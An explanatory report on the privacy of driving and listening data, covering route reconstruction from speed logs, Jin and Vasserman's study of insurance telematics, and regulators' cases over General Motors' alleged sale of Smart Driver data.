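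Speed multiplied by time gives distance, so the speed record shows how far the car went between one stop or slow turn and the next. Software can compare those distances with a map and discard every route that doesn't fit. A car that drives 400 metres, slows for a turn and drives another 900 metres before stopping could have taken only some of the roads near its starting point. The method is limited because left and right turns can look identical in a record of speed, and slowing for a pothole can look like a turn.

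Steering data removes most of the ambiguity in reconstructing a route from speed alone. In *CANTraj*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six published methods and several of their own on 776 drives by 94 people. They counted a route as recovered if at least 80% of the true path lay within 50 metres of the predicted one. Given the starting point and direction, their map-based method recovered 56% of five-minute routes from speed alone, and 87% when it also had the steering angle. Its typical error was 43 metres, compared with 921 metres without a map to correct the small errors that build up along the way.

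Another method, which analyses the whole five minutes at once, still recovered 81% of routes without information about which way the car was facing at the start. The map-based methods also remained largely effective when Wang and colleagues rounded speed to the nearest metre per second or steering to the nearest ten degrees.

All of these methods received the starting position or, in two cases, a small area around it. An insurer would often know roughly where that is, since customers normally state where they keep the car, but someone who stole an anonymous log would have to find it another way. The dataset also leaves out the first and last two minutes of every drive, so the tests show that software can follow a car across a city, but not how often it could identify the house where the trip ended.

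Many insurance programs record far less detail than continuous steering angles. *Breaching the privacy of connected vehicles network* (2019) notes that an earlier route-finding method needed at least two speed readings a second, and bases its own method on average speeds. Reconstructing a route would be much harder from a log of only the number of hard stops per trip. Other programs collect location directly, so the route does not need to be reconstructed.

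### How a few places identify a person

Removing the driver's name from a location record gives limited protection, because few people share the same combination of places. In a city with a million drivers, one in a thousand might live in a given neighbourhood and one in a thousand might work in a given district. If home and work were unrelated, about one driver would match both (1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1). In reality, neighbours are more likely to work in the same places, so a few more people would match, but regular trips to a gym or a school would soon narrow them down.

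In the classic 2013 study *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analyzed 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. Four location points per person, each accurate only to the hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them.

Once a record has been singled out, naming its owner still requires a link to other information. Parking locations, which General Motors sold, often provide that link, because the place where a car spends most nights is probably its owner's home. Periodically changing a car's identification number doesn't necessarily prevent tracking. *Map-aided Dead-reckoning* (2016), a study of insurance telematics, notes that location updates close together in time and space probably come from the same vehicle, so someone could reconnect them.

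### Why a history reveals more than one song

A single song is poor evidence about a person because people play different things at different times. Averaging many songs removes most of that variation. Suppose 20% of the variation in how cheerful songs are comes from lasting differences between listeners, and the rest from the occasion. If each song is a separate choice, the share of variation in a listener's average that reflects lasting taste is:

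reliability = 0.2*n* / (0.2*n* + 0.8)

As a measure of someone's lasting taste, one song has a reliability of 0.2, while the average of 16 songs reaches 0.8 and the average of 400 reaches 0.99. If lasting taste has a correlation of 0.25 with some personality trait, the average's correlation with that trait is 0.25 times the square root of the reliability. It rises from 0.11 for one song to 0.22 for 16 songs and 0.25 for 400. A longer history can't raise it above 0.25, so a company can know someone's taste in great detail and still predict their personality badly.

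But a listening history contains more than average taste. *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations* uses logs from the streaming service Deezer, which include the time and length of each play, the device, the listener's city and whether the listener chose the song or an algorithm recommended it. A company could use such logs to learn when someone gets up, commutes and goes to bed, and to notice when the pattern changes. *Modeling Activity-Driven Music Listening with PACE* (2024) uses weekly patterns to characterise how people use music alongside other activities, and notes that logs can reveal behaviour that listeners aren't aware of or wouldn't mention if asked.

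Driving data also reveals more as it builds up, because a year of trips shows a person's routine, while a single trip may be an unusual errand. The ten-second identification of drivers also depended on stored data, because the software had to learn how each person drove before it could recognise them.

How much a driver reveals at an intersection depends on whether the signal is kept. If the autonomous car deletes the song after crossing, the driver has revealed one title. But if the operator stores it with the number plate, which the car's cameras could read, each encounter with any car in the fleet adds another song, time and place to the same record. In 2016, *Map-aided Dead-reckoning* reported that insurance telematics companies normally kept their data indefinitely.

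### From prediction to manipulation

Manipulation is a different harm from somebody learning something about the driver, because it can happen even if no human ever looks at the data. A model that predicts how people behave in each mood can help a company choose the music, price or message most likely to produce the behaviour it wants.

To influence people with music, a company needs to know what the music causes, not just what it predicts. If tired people happen to choose quiet songs and also drive slowly, a quiet song predicts slow driving, but playing one to an alert driver may do nothing. Liebman and Stone's experiment provides some evidence that music affects driving, because the researchers chose the songs and the students then drove differently. If anything, it is better evidence that a car could influence its driver with music than that it could learn much from a song the driver picked.

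Personal histories would make such influence more effective. Drivers in the Ford study reacted to tempo in opposite ways, so a system that treated everyone alike would often backfire. A system with a record of each driver's past responses could choose songs to suit that driver. Cecconello and colleagues describe a step in this direction, an ordinary music recommender that used inferred personality. This improved its personalisation, but the recommender treated some groups of listeners unfairly.

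The more worrying uses remain speculative. The driving experiments measured speed and safety, and the streaming studies measured traits and moods. None of them changed a price or timed a sales message for a listener's weak moment. Low mood is the obvious concern. Jones and colleagues hope that flagging it will bring help to struggling students, but a gambling app could use the same flag to decide when to send an offer. Whether that would work depends on how well listening reveals mood. Jones and colleagues are optimistic that it does, but Sust's results were weak.

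Keeping the data inside the car would protect the driver from strangers, data brokers and thieves, but it wouldn't prevent the car's own software from influencing the driver. The software could infer the driver's mood, choose the next song and observe the effect without sending data to anyone.

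## Who agrees to have their driving monitored for cheaper insurance, and does it work?

Insurers already use driving data openly to influence how their customers drive, with discounts for good scores and a beep after a hard stop. The best evidence on who accepts monitoring comes from a large US insurer, where most new customers declined it even though it could lower their premiums. Those who accepted made about 30% fewer claims while the device was in the car, but their claims rose again after they unplugged it.

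### How the program worked

In *Buying Data from Consumers*, the economists Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied more than a million of the insurer's customers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, when it introduced monitoring. They had data on the price the company offered each driver, what the driver chose and what claims followed, along with matching quotes from the company's five largest competitors. They included only policies with one driver and one car, so the person who signed up was also the driver.

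The insurer invited only new customers, who had to decide about monitoring before they saw the prices for different levels of coverage. Those who agreed received a small device in the mail and plugged it into the car. They had until the end of the fifth month to record 100 to 150 days of driving. The insurer told them it tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, but it didn't explain exactly how it calculated the discount from these. It didn't use the data to handle accident claims.

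Volunteers got an average of 4.6% off their first six months' premium for joining. Those who finished the monitoring got an average of about 7% off at renewal, and the discount continued at later renewals, though a bad score could lead to a surcharge. Customers who refused paid the normal price.

About 10–20% of customers finished monitoring, depending on the state and year. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all in the first two months, when the insurer told drivers what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty. This trial period let people make a better-informed choice than they could have made at sign-up, but anyone who quit later got the largest possible surcharge.

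### Safer people or safer driving?

Monitored drivers made fewer claims than other customers, but this alone doesn't show that the device improved anyone's driving, because careful people might have been more likely to sign up. Jin and Vasserman could separate the two explanations because monitoring was temporary. A naturally careful driver stays careful after unplugging the device, while someone who drove carefully only because the insurer was monitoring them may return to old habits.

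They therefore compared the volunteers' claims during monitoring with the same people's claims over the following year. Claims might have changed during that time for other reasons, so they subtracted the change among customers who had refused:

effect of monitoring = (rise in volunteers' claims after monitoring) − (rise in other customers' claims over the same period)

They also adjusted for the information the insurer used to set prices, such as age and accident history. The table shows roughly how many liability claims their estimates imply for 1,000 drivers over six months. These claims arise from accidents that were at least partly the driver's fault.

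| Group | Claims per 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|
| Customers without monitoring | 45 |
| Similar customers during monitoring | 31 |
| The same customers after monitoring | 40 |

During monitoring, the volunteers made 14 fewer claims than the other customers. The gap shrank to five after monitoring ended, so a temporary change in driving explains nine of the 14 claims, or 64%. The other five reflect a lasting difference between people who volunteer and people who don't.

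A drop from 40 claims to 31 is about 23%. The average finisher used the device for only 142 of the period's roughly 182 days, so Jin and Vasserman scaled the figure up to estimate the effect of six full months of monitoring (23% × 182 ÷ 142 ≈ 30%). In later periods, when neither group had a device, claims in the two groups changed in parallel, which makes it less likely that something else caused the volunteers' claims to rise.

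The 30% figure counts claims per driver, not per mile, and the score penalised high mileage, so some volunteers may have driven less instead of driving better. Jin and Vasserman also can't tell how much of the effect came from the money and how much from drivers knowing they were being watched. They warn that people who refused may be less able to change how they drive, in which case monitoring everyone would have a smaller average effect.

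The monitoring score helped predict claims. Drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the six months after monitoring. Grouped by score, finishers ranged from 60% safer to 40% riskier than unmonitored customers. Overall, finishers were 22% safer in those six months. That is twice the lasting gap in the table (5 out of 45, or 11%), perhaps because the table's estimates cover a longer period and adjust for what the insurer already knew.

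A revised version of Jin and Vasserman's study keeps the 30% figure. The economics index EconPapers still listed the study only as a working paper in January 2026.

### How much do people dislike monitoring?

Jin and Vasserman inferred how much drivers dislike monitoring from their choices rather than by asking them. In their model, a driver tends to accept monitoring if the expected benefit outweighs the dislike of it. If many people turn down an offer that would save them money, Jin and Vasserman treat this as evidence that they dislike being monitored. They estimated that this dislike was equivalent to losing $93 on average, or 12% of a year's premium.

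A rough calculation shows why so few people accepted. The average liability premium was $380 for six months. The joining discount would save about $17, and the renewal discount would save about $27 over the next six months. The total first-year saving of about $44 is less than half of $93.

The $93 includes the effort of driving more carefully, the nuisance of fitting the device and any misunderstanding of the offer, as well as the value people place on privacy, and the data can't separate these. The model assumes that customers think only one year ahead. The renewal discount lasted longer than that, so if people took the later savings into account and still refused, they must have disliked monitoring even more. The model also assumes that drivers know how risky they are. If many safe drivers wrongly feared a bad score, the true dislike would be smaller.

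Safer drivers disliked monitoring less, as did older and more educated people. But many safe drivers refused it, so a refusal wasn't strong evidence of bad driving. According to Jin and Vasserman, this helped prevent *unravelling*, in which refusing comes to suggest bad driving and one driver after another agrees to be monitored.

### What do people charge for other data?

Researchers have also measured the price of personal data by offering to buy it. Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, ran two experiments, each asking 1,250 American users of X, formerly Twitter, whether they would sell their X archive and for how much. In one version, a computer had drawn a secret price, and the sale would go ahead only if the participant asked for no more than that. This method encourages honesty, because someone who exaggerates their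 price risks losing a sale they would have been happy to make.

Between 62% and 67% of participants were willing to sell their data, and most of the prices were between $0.25 and $2. The researchers had suggested prices in that range, which may have influenced the answers. They never collected the data, though participants learned this only at the end. A tool to remove sensitive information before the sale made no significant difference to participants' willingness to sell.

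In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, Wu (2025) ran an experiment in which people actually shared identifiable psychological data. When Wu pointed out that the recipient could make money by reselling the data, fewer people took part and they demanded higher prices. The number of additional people who might see the data didn't explain this, so participants seemed to object to the resale itself. A driver might likewise let an insurer use braking data but object if the insurer sold it to an advertiser.

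Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) argue in *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data* that people have trouble judging what their own data is worth, which is one reason not to treat either $2 or $93 as the price of privacy. An X archive records the past and won't affect the seller's car insurance, while a monitoring device tracks someone for months and can raise their premium. Sending a song to an autonomous car would require neither a device nor a score, so people might mind it less.

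### Who gets the money?

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the program produced a total gain of $13.30 per driver per year. Consumers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its competitors lost $6.20. These averages include drivers who refused monitoring. The consumer figure subtracts drivers' dislike of being watched, but not harms they didn't foresee when they signed up, such as a data breach.

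Most of the gain came from fewer accidents, and it would have been $4.80 if drivers hadn't changed how they drove. The rest of the gain came mainly from more accurate pricing, which let safe drivers buy insurance at a price closer to what it cost to insure them.

The insurer made money because it was the only company that knew which volunteers were safe. If a driver's score shows that they cost 30% less to insure than expected, the insurer can keep them with a much smaller discount, because competitors can't see the score and still quote their usual price. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers who earned discounts were less likely than others to leave over price.

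### What if the insurer had to share its data?

Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that would make the insurer share its monitoring data so that competitors could offer safe drivers a better deal. They concluded that the rule would reduce monitoring and leave consumers worse off. An insurer has to offer people a discount to join, and it recovers the money later by earning more from the safe drivers it finds. If competitors could see the scores and win over those drivers, the insurer would have less reason to offer a generous discount at the start.

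The table shows the simulation results. The share of drivers monitored is lower here than the 10–20% above because it is a share of the whole market, including other insurers' customers.

| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices, private data | Most profitable prices, public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Consumers' gain per driver per year, compared with actual prices | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

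Public data makes consumers worse off than in the middle column, but $2.20 better off than under the prices the insurer actually charged. Slightly more people would also accept monitoring than under those actual prices. Jin and Vasserman have a good reason to use the middle column, since the insurer chooses its prices freely in both simulations, so only the rule differs. But the insurer didn't charge the middle column's prices in reality, partly because of pressure from regulators. The simulation doesn't show whether sharing the data would help or hurt consumers if that pressure continued.

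The simulation also assumes that competitors don't start monitoring programs, although Jin and Vasserman expect the overall result would hold even if they did. They suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer keeps the data to itself for a short time and then has to share it. The effect on privacy would depend greatly on whether the data went to every competitor automatically or only to those the driver chose.

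### Do other studies find safer driving?

Omri Ben-Shahar, a University of Chicago law professor who strongly supports monitoring, reviews several studies of its effects in *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology* (2023). In one, Soleymanian and colleagues used daily data from an insurer and found that customers braked hard 21% less often after the first couple of months. Young urban drivers improved most. Customers also braked hard less often the day after receiving a safety alert, which suggests that the feedback itself helped.

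The insurer had rated the customers who joined that program as riskier than average, whereas Jin and Vasserman found that safer people volunteered. Both could be true, because Jin and Vasserman compared people who looked equally risky to the insurer, and a careful driver with a high premium, such as a cautious 20-year-old, has the most to gain from proving that they drive safely.

Drivers can brake hard less often without driving more safely. *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, from Consumers' Checkbook, cites a warning from car-testing experts at Consumer Reports that drivers might roll through stop signs to avoid the penalty for hard braking. So studies that count accidents are more convincing than studies that only measure hard braking.

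Financial incentives also seem to reduce speeding. In a Dutch trial that Ben-Shahar describes, drivers could earn up to 50 euros a month for keeping to the speed limit, and speeding fell by 14%. In a Swedish trial, all participants received a lump sum, but some lost part of it each time they sped. Violations fell by 64% among drivers who faced this penalty and by 15% among those who were tracked without it.

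A later study by Jin, however, found that drivers didn't change how much they used handheld phones when their insurance coverage changed or when weather made it more dangerous, but a single text-message warning produced a lasting 15% reduction. Jin concludes that people often take this risk because they aren't paying attention to it, so for some dangerous habits a reminder might achieve part of the benefit without a personalised price.

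### How many lives could monitoring save?

About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. In *Fear of Data*, Ben-Shahar argues that monitoring reduces fatal accidents by roughly 30%, and that regulators who restrict it are giving up thousands of lives to prevent much smaller harms. Ben-Shahar mainly criticises California, which doesn't let insurers set prices using driving behaviour, and states such as New York, where insurers may use the data only to lower premiums. Ben-Shahar also argues more broadly that privacy laws block useful technology without protecting people.

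The argument deserves serious consideration, because privacy advocates rarely quantify the downsides of their restrictions. But the evidence for a 30% reduction in deaths is weak. Jin and Vasserman measured liability claims, most of which don't involve a death. Ben-Shahar also cites a study by Reimers and Shiller, in which fatal accidents fell by 4.61% after about 9% of drivers had enrolled in monitoring. If the whole decrease came from those drivers, their own fatal accidents must have fallen by about 51% (4.61 ÷ 9), which Ben-Shahar admits "seems almost too good to be true".

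There are reasons to doubt it. Reimers and Shiller took the programs' starting dates from public filings. Jin and Vasserman, who had the insurer's records, report that those dates were up to four years too early for the program they studied. They also cite an estimate that under 4% of the market had monitoring in 2014. Dividing by 4% instead of 9% gives a reduction of 115%, which is impossible.

If 15% of US drivers were constantly monitored and deaths among them fell by 30%, about 1,800 fewer people would die each year (40,000 annual deaths × 0.15 × 0.30). Applying the 30% reduction to every driver would bring that to 12,000, but this assumes that people who refuse monitoring would respond as well as those who volunteer.

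In Jin and Vasserman's study, the change in driving ended when the monitoring did. A program that monitors new customers for only five months would therefore save far fewer lives than a permanent one. Permanent monitoring would also collect much more data, and people would probably dislike it more than they disliked a few months with a plug-in device.

Ben-Shahar's other main argument is that monitoring could make pricing fairer. Traditional pricing relies on factors like marital status, although a 28-year-old man "does not become a better driver the morning after his wedding". People with poor credit pay on average $1,566 a year more than people with the best credit. Driving data could replace such factors, as some consumer advocates also hope. But the insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study applied its monitoring discount to its usual price, which still depended on credit history. Monitoring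 makes pricing fairer in this way only if insurers stop using the old factors or give them less weight.

### Night shifts and hidden rules

The insurer in the study gave customers worse scores for driving at night. Night driving may well be more dangerous, but a nurse on the night shift can't choose when to drive home. The nurse could brake gently, keep to the speed limit and still get a worse score than a less careful driver who works during the day.

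Better explanations would help only with the things people can change. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) tests ways of telling customers how to reduce their predicted risk, using artificial data modelled on a Canadian insurance program. In one example, a driver who mostly drives in the evening rush hour has a predicted claim frequency of 22%. One suggestion includes giving up rush-hour driving entirely. Another, switching to the morning rush hour and avoiding extreme braking and acceleration, would cut the prediction to 7%. The method assumes drivers can choose when they travel, but for many people that depends on their employer.

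Consumers' Checkbook found that insurers' websites describe their tracking vaguely and give few details about how they score drivers. Of the programs Consumer Reports examined, only GEICO's clearly defined "distracted driving". GEICO's app can penalise the driver if a passenger uses the phone, and Progressive acknowledges that its technology can't recognise defensive driving. Drivers who don't know the scoring rules can't correct such mistakes or learn much from their scores about how to drive more safely.

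The lack of transparency matters more when insurers can use the data for more than measuring risk. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) proposes learning each driver's sensitivity to price from telematics, so that insurers can adjust premiums to encourage safer driving. An insurer could use the same knowledge to identify drivers who would accept a higher price. Jin and Vasserman note that US regulators generally don't allow insurers to set prices this way, and 15 states explicitly outlaw it.

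### When does a discount become pressure?

A discount for people who accept monitoring can gradually turn into a penalty for those who refuse. If an insurer raises everyone's price by 10% and then offers monitored drivers 10% off, it can advertise a discount even though those drivers pay about what they did before and everyone else pays 10% more to keep their privacy. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study didn't do this. Their model suggests that its most profitable surcharge on unmonitored customers would have been only 2.7%, because a larger one would have driven too many of them to competitors.

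That protection depends on competitors continuing to offer reasonable prices without monitoring. Such prices were easy to find in 2014, but nine of the ten largest US insurers now have telematics programs, according to Consumers' Checkbook. Many give 10% or 15% off immediately, far more than the 4.6% in the study, and some may raise premiums for drivers who score badly. Grieve reports in *To Save Money on Insurance, Drivers Are Agreeing to 'Incredibly Intrusive' Monitoring* that rising premiums are leading more people to consider these programs. A 15% discount saves $150 on a $1,000 premium and $300 on a $2,000 one, so the offer becomes harder to refuse as insurance gets more expensive, especially for someone struggling to pay. Most states require drivers to have liability insurance, so they can't simply go without it.

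Customers could refuse monitoring in the program that Jin and Vasserman studied, and most did, so Liebman and Stone's description of insurers' apps as "mandated" doesn't fit that program. It does fit a few companies, including Root and Metromile, which require monitoring from every customer, according to Consumers' Checkbook. Their customers can still choose another insurer, and the Consumer Federation of America wants regulators to ensure that nobody has to accept telematics to get car insurance.

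## What happened when General Motors sold data from an opt-in driving feature?

Drivers who join Root or Metromile know that an insurer is monitoring them, but General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of people in Smart Driver, a feature it offered as a way to improve their driving. Regulators allege that GM sold their data to companies that supplied car insurers, and that some drivers paid higher premiums as a result. GM settled with the federal government, California and a coalition of other states before any court had decided whether the allegations were true.

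### How the sales began

OnStar, GM's connected-car service, needs a car's location to give directions or summon an ambulance after a crash. In 2016 GM began collecting data through Smart Driver, an OnStar feature. Smart Driver recorded habits such as hard braking and rapid acceleration, and gave drivers feedback through an app designed to feel like a game.

The most detailed public account of what happened next is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which gives one side's version of events. According to the complaint, GM kept driving data for years after it had stopped being useful for OnStar or Smart Driver. In 2020 GM started selling the data to LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, two data brokers, which are companies that collect personal information and sell it to other businesses. The brokers wanted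 to build a product that rated individual drivers for car insurers, and GM stood to earn more as they kept receiving data and updating the ratings.

GM made about $20 million nationwide from these deals. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports nearly 10.3 million drivers in the later multistate case. That is roughly $2 per driver, or less if GM also sold data on people in states outside that case.

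A driver could lose far more than $2. The average six-month premium in Jin and Vasserman's study was $380, so a 5% increase, for example, would cost $38 a year. Drivers with good ratings might have saved similar amounts.

### One trip, from the car to a quote

Suppose a driver braked hard on the way to a clinic in 2022. The car sent GM a record of the hard stop and its location through OnStar. The FTC alleges that GM collected some customers' locations every three seconds, which would be 400 readings on a 20-minute trip. When the driver parked and switched off the ignition, GM also received the location of the clinic's car park.

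GM could use the record of a hard stop to give the driver feedback in the app. According to the California complaint, it also sold such records to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, along with drivers' names and addresses. Verisk's contract required GM to remove precise locations, but LexisNexis received them and could see where a driver had braked and which clinic they had visited. LexisNexis didn't use precise locations in its ratings, even in states that allowed insurers to use driving data.

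The brokers turned these records into driver ratings. When the driver later asked for a quote, an insurer outside California could order a report from a broker and use it to set the price or refuse coverage. The insurer could do this without dealing with GM, even if the driver had never joined a usage-based insurance program. The quote wouldn't show the driver that the hard stop had contributed to the price.

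The parking locations are the hardest part of this to defend, because they could show visits to hospitals or protests and added nothing to the rating. GM also supplied the names, so no special software was needed to work out whose trips they were. When investigators asked why it had sent locations to LexisNexis but not to Verisk, GM replied that the contracts required it.

### What had drivers agreed to?

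GM presented Smart Driver as an opt-in feature, but the FTC alleges that the enrolment process was confusing and that some customers didn't know they had joined. One customer who had signed up for OnStar complained to GM after discovering the data sales: "They said nothing about reporting it to a third party."

Customers wouldn't have learned much about the sale by reading the sign-up screens more carefully. According to the California complaint, GM told customers on the Smart Driver screen that it would use their driving data to give them insights into their driving and help them improve. On the OnStar screens, GM said that it shared data to develop or improve its services, and that it might share data with another company if the customer had chosen that company's service or authorised it to request the data.

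GM's privacy policy listed usage-based insurance as an example of such a service. A driver who read the policy carefully could reasonably have concluded that an insurer would get the data only if the driver asked for that kind of insurance. The complaint alleges that GM sold the data whether or not drivers had authorised anything.

Californians also had the right, under the California Consumer Privacy Act, to know about sales of their personal information and to opt out. In its notice under that law, GM denied selling data on customers' behaviour or location. It offered an opt-out, including on its website, but using it had no effect on the data GM sent to LexisNexis and Verisk.

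GM's internal rules should have prevented the sale. Its 2019 privacy policy gave a very similar example, in which a notice said that GM collected data for one service and didn't mention marketing. Under the policy, GM shouldn't then use the data for marketing without further notice or consent. The policy also required risk assessments, but GM couldn't produce one that analysed the original decision to sell to the brokers.

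### Exposure and GM's reply

California's privacy agency could have discovered the sales in 2023, when it asked GM how the company disclosed driving and location data. According to the complaint, GM mentioned only harmless recipients, such as emergency responders and companies that customers had chosen themselves. The public learned about the sales on 11 March 2024, when the *New York Times* reported that some insurers had raised drivers' rates using data from GM.

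GM announced that it was stopping the sales immediately. It ended Smart Driver less than two months after the article, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). In a statement about its federal settlement, GM (2025) said it had created Smart Driver "to promote safer driving behavior" and ended it "due to customer feedback". It also confirmed its past "telematics relationships" with LexisNexis and Verisk and said it had ended them.

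GM has acknowledged the program and its dealings with the brokers, but it has not admitted deceiving anyone. The Napa Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), which put the California settlement into effect, states that GM admits no liability and that there was no trial. The FTC called the same conduct an "egregious betrayal of consumers' trust".

GM's point about safety has some support. Ben-Shahar's review includes evidence that customers of one insurer braked hard less often when they received feedback, and Smart Driver might have had a similar effect. But selling the data secretly couldn't have added much to that effect, because people don't drive more carefully to earn a discount they don't know about. Most of the gain in Jin and Vasserman's study came from safer driving, which suggests that secret monitoring loses most of the benefit.

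### What GM agreed to

The table compares the three settlements.

| | FTC | California | 35 states and the District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Final on 14 January 2026 | Judgment on 12 May 2026 | Announced on 29 October 2026 |
| Payment | None | $12.75 million | $220 million |
| Consent | Express consent before GM collects, uses or shares data, with exceptions | Separate consent for each unrelated feature, with exceptions | Express consent before GM collects or shares data |
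| Other duties | Let customers nationwide request and delete their data | Delete old driving data within 180 days, with exceptions | Internal and external privacy assessments, and oversight of dealerships |

The FTC's order lasts 20 years. For the first five, GM may not disclose location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on people for insurers, lenders and others. After that, GM can share the data with them again if the driver gives express consent. Each violation of the order could cost GM up to $51,744.

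California's judgment bars GM for five years from selling or disclosing the driving data to consumer reporting agencies, but only "absent CONSENT". That is slightly weaker than the "ban" on selling driving data to data brokers announced in the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). The difference matters little in practice before 2031, because the FTC's order applies in California too.

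Under the judgment, GM may ask customers whether it can keep their old driving data. If they refuse or don't reply within 30 days, it must delete the data, except what it needs for purposes such as legal claims and safety recalls. Data that GM has already sold is harder to get back. LexisNexis and Verisk weren't defendants in the case. GM can't sell or disclose more data to a former buyer until that buyer confirms receiving a request to delete the old data, but the buyer doesn't have to confirm that it has deleted anything.

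The California judgment, unlike the FTC's order, doesn't cover listening data. It wouldn't require GM to get separate consent before collecting a record of what someone listened to on the way to work, though the state's general privacy law would still apply.

GM must also send California regular reports on its privacy practices. The reports must describe GM's notices to customers and show how the notices comply, for instance by quoting the exact sentence about data sharing and explaining whether and how a customer will see it. This is a sensible way to test a notice, but a screen's design can still influence the choices of people who have read it.

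Car dealers are part of the problem because they often help customers set up a new car. The California judgment requires GM to use its training materials and incentive programs to instruct dealership staff to let customers review the privacy notices themselves before enrolment. The multistate settlement also includes training and oversight, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*.

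In May, GM stressed that the California settlement concerned "a product we discontinued in 2024" (Insurance Journal, *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe*, 2026). In October, it repeated that it is committed to being clear about what data it uses and what choices customers have (Claims Journal, *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy*, 2026).

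### Are the penalties large enough?

The two payments total $232.75 million, more than 11 times what GM reportedly earned from the sales. A company deciding whether to sell data would also consider how likely it was to be caught. If it expected to earn $20 million and to pay $232.75 million if caught, the sales would be profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 8.6% (20 ÷ 232.75). Legal costs and lost customers, which this calculation leaves out, would make selling less attractive.

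California accepted $12.75 million from GM, far less than the penalties it sought could have totaled. Its complaint asked for $2,663 from each defendant for every ordinary violation of the privacy act. The state says that GM sold the data of "hundreds of thousands" of Californians. If that means at least 200,000 people, one violation for each would come to more than $530 million against a single defendant, while the settlement comes to at most about $64 per person.

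None of the California money goes to those drivers. Half goes to four counties and a state fund for enforcing competition law, and the other half goes to privacy funds. The states in the larger settlement also receive their own shares. Oregon, which led the case with Washington, gets more than $10.4 million, according to Nguyen's (2026) *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*.

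Drivers have also sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, in Atlanta, is handling their cases together. In April 2026, the court's *Opinion and Order* (2026) partly granted LexisNexis's and Verisk's requests to dismiss the claims against them. DiCello Levitt, a law firm representing the drivers, says the case against GM and OnStar can go ahead, with claims that include invasion of privacy and violations of the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so the drivers still have to prove them.

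### Why didn't Californians pay more?

California's investigators examined whether the sales had raised premiums in the state. They found that insurers hadn't ordered any reports on California drivers from the two brokers. State law prohibits insurers from using driving data to set rates.

GM sold the same kinds of data to the same brokers in California as in other states, and its customers hadn't agreed to the sales in either place. Californians had a legal right to opt out, but the opt-out didn't work. California's ban on using driving data to set premiums seems to have protected them anyway, because it doesn't depend on consent.

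This evidence is weaker than an experiment. California has an interest in praising its own law, and even in its complaint it calls the law only the "likely" reason insurers ordered no reports. But insurers were buying the data in other states, and it is hard to think of another reason they would have shown no interest in data on hundreds of thousands of Californians.

The ban protected Californians' premiums much better than their privacy. LexisNexis still received their names, addresses and parking locations, which a data breach could have exposed. The brokers also paid for data that insurers in the state couldn't use, perhaps because the brokers were buying data nationwide.

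California argued that General Motors broke the state's data minimisation rule by selling the driving data, because insurers could never lawfully use it. This was California's first case enforcing that rule.

The state also relied on purpose limitation. It compared the sales to an example in its regulations, in which a company collects files for cloud storage and then uses them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. In the state's view, telling drivers about the insurance purpose probably wouldn't have been enough, because rating them for insurers had so little to do with the service the drivers had requested.

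California's use ban also rules out the discounts and possible safety gains of voluntary monitoring. A law could instead let insurers use driving data only when the customer expressly asks them to. That would keep more of the benefits, but it would work only if companies were honest about consent and regulators could catch the ones that weren't. In GM's case, the alleged sales went on for about four years before a newspaper exposed them.

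### Driving data from phone apps

Insurers can also get driving data without a carmaker's help. On 13 January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity over data collected from people's phones. Arity had created a software development kit, ready-made code that other companies can build into their apps. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, this was Texas's first lawsuit under its Data Privacy and Security Act. Texas also accuses the companies of breaking its data broker and insurance laws.

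WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) summarises the allegations. Allstate, through Arity, paid app developers millions of dollars to include the code in apps such as Life360, Routely and Fuel Rewards. The code recorded location, movement and speed every 15 seconds or less. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 200 metres in 15 seconds, so the records would usually be detailed enough to follow its route. The database covered more than 45 million Americans, over four times the number of drivers in the multistate case against GM.

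Texas alleges that the companies sought out apps that already had location features so that users wouldn't notice anything unusual. Someone who wants an app to show their family where they are has to let it see their location. If the app contains Arity's code, the same permission can let an insurer get a record of their driving. The user agreed to share their location for a different purpose, much like the customers who joined Smart Driver for feedback.

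Phone data is also less reliable because a phone goes wherever its owner goes, including in a friend's car or on a bus. The software has to work out whether the owner was driving, and if it gets this wrong, a careful driver could pay more for insurance because of somebody else's hard braking.

Allstate denies wrongdoing. It told InsuranceNewsNet that Arity helps people get the most accurate price "after they consent in a simple and transparent way" (*Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data*). In a later statement, it said that people who share driving data through these apps can get emergency assistance, fuel-efficiency tracking and personalised insurance rates, and it described the process as an "explicit opt-in" (KSL, *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*). The main factual dispute is whether that description is accurate, and no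 court has yet resolved it.

### Where the Allstate cases stand

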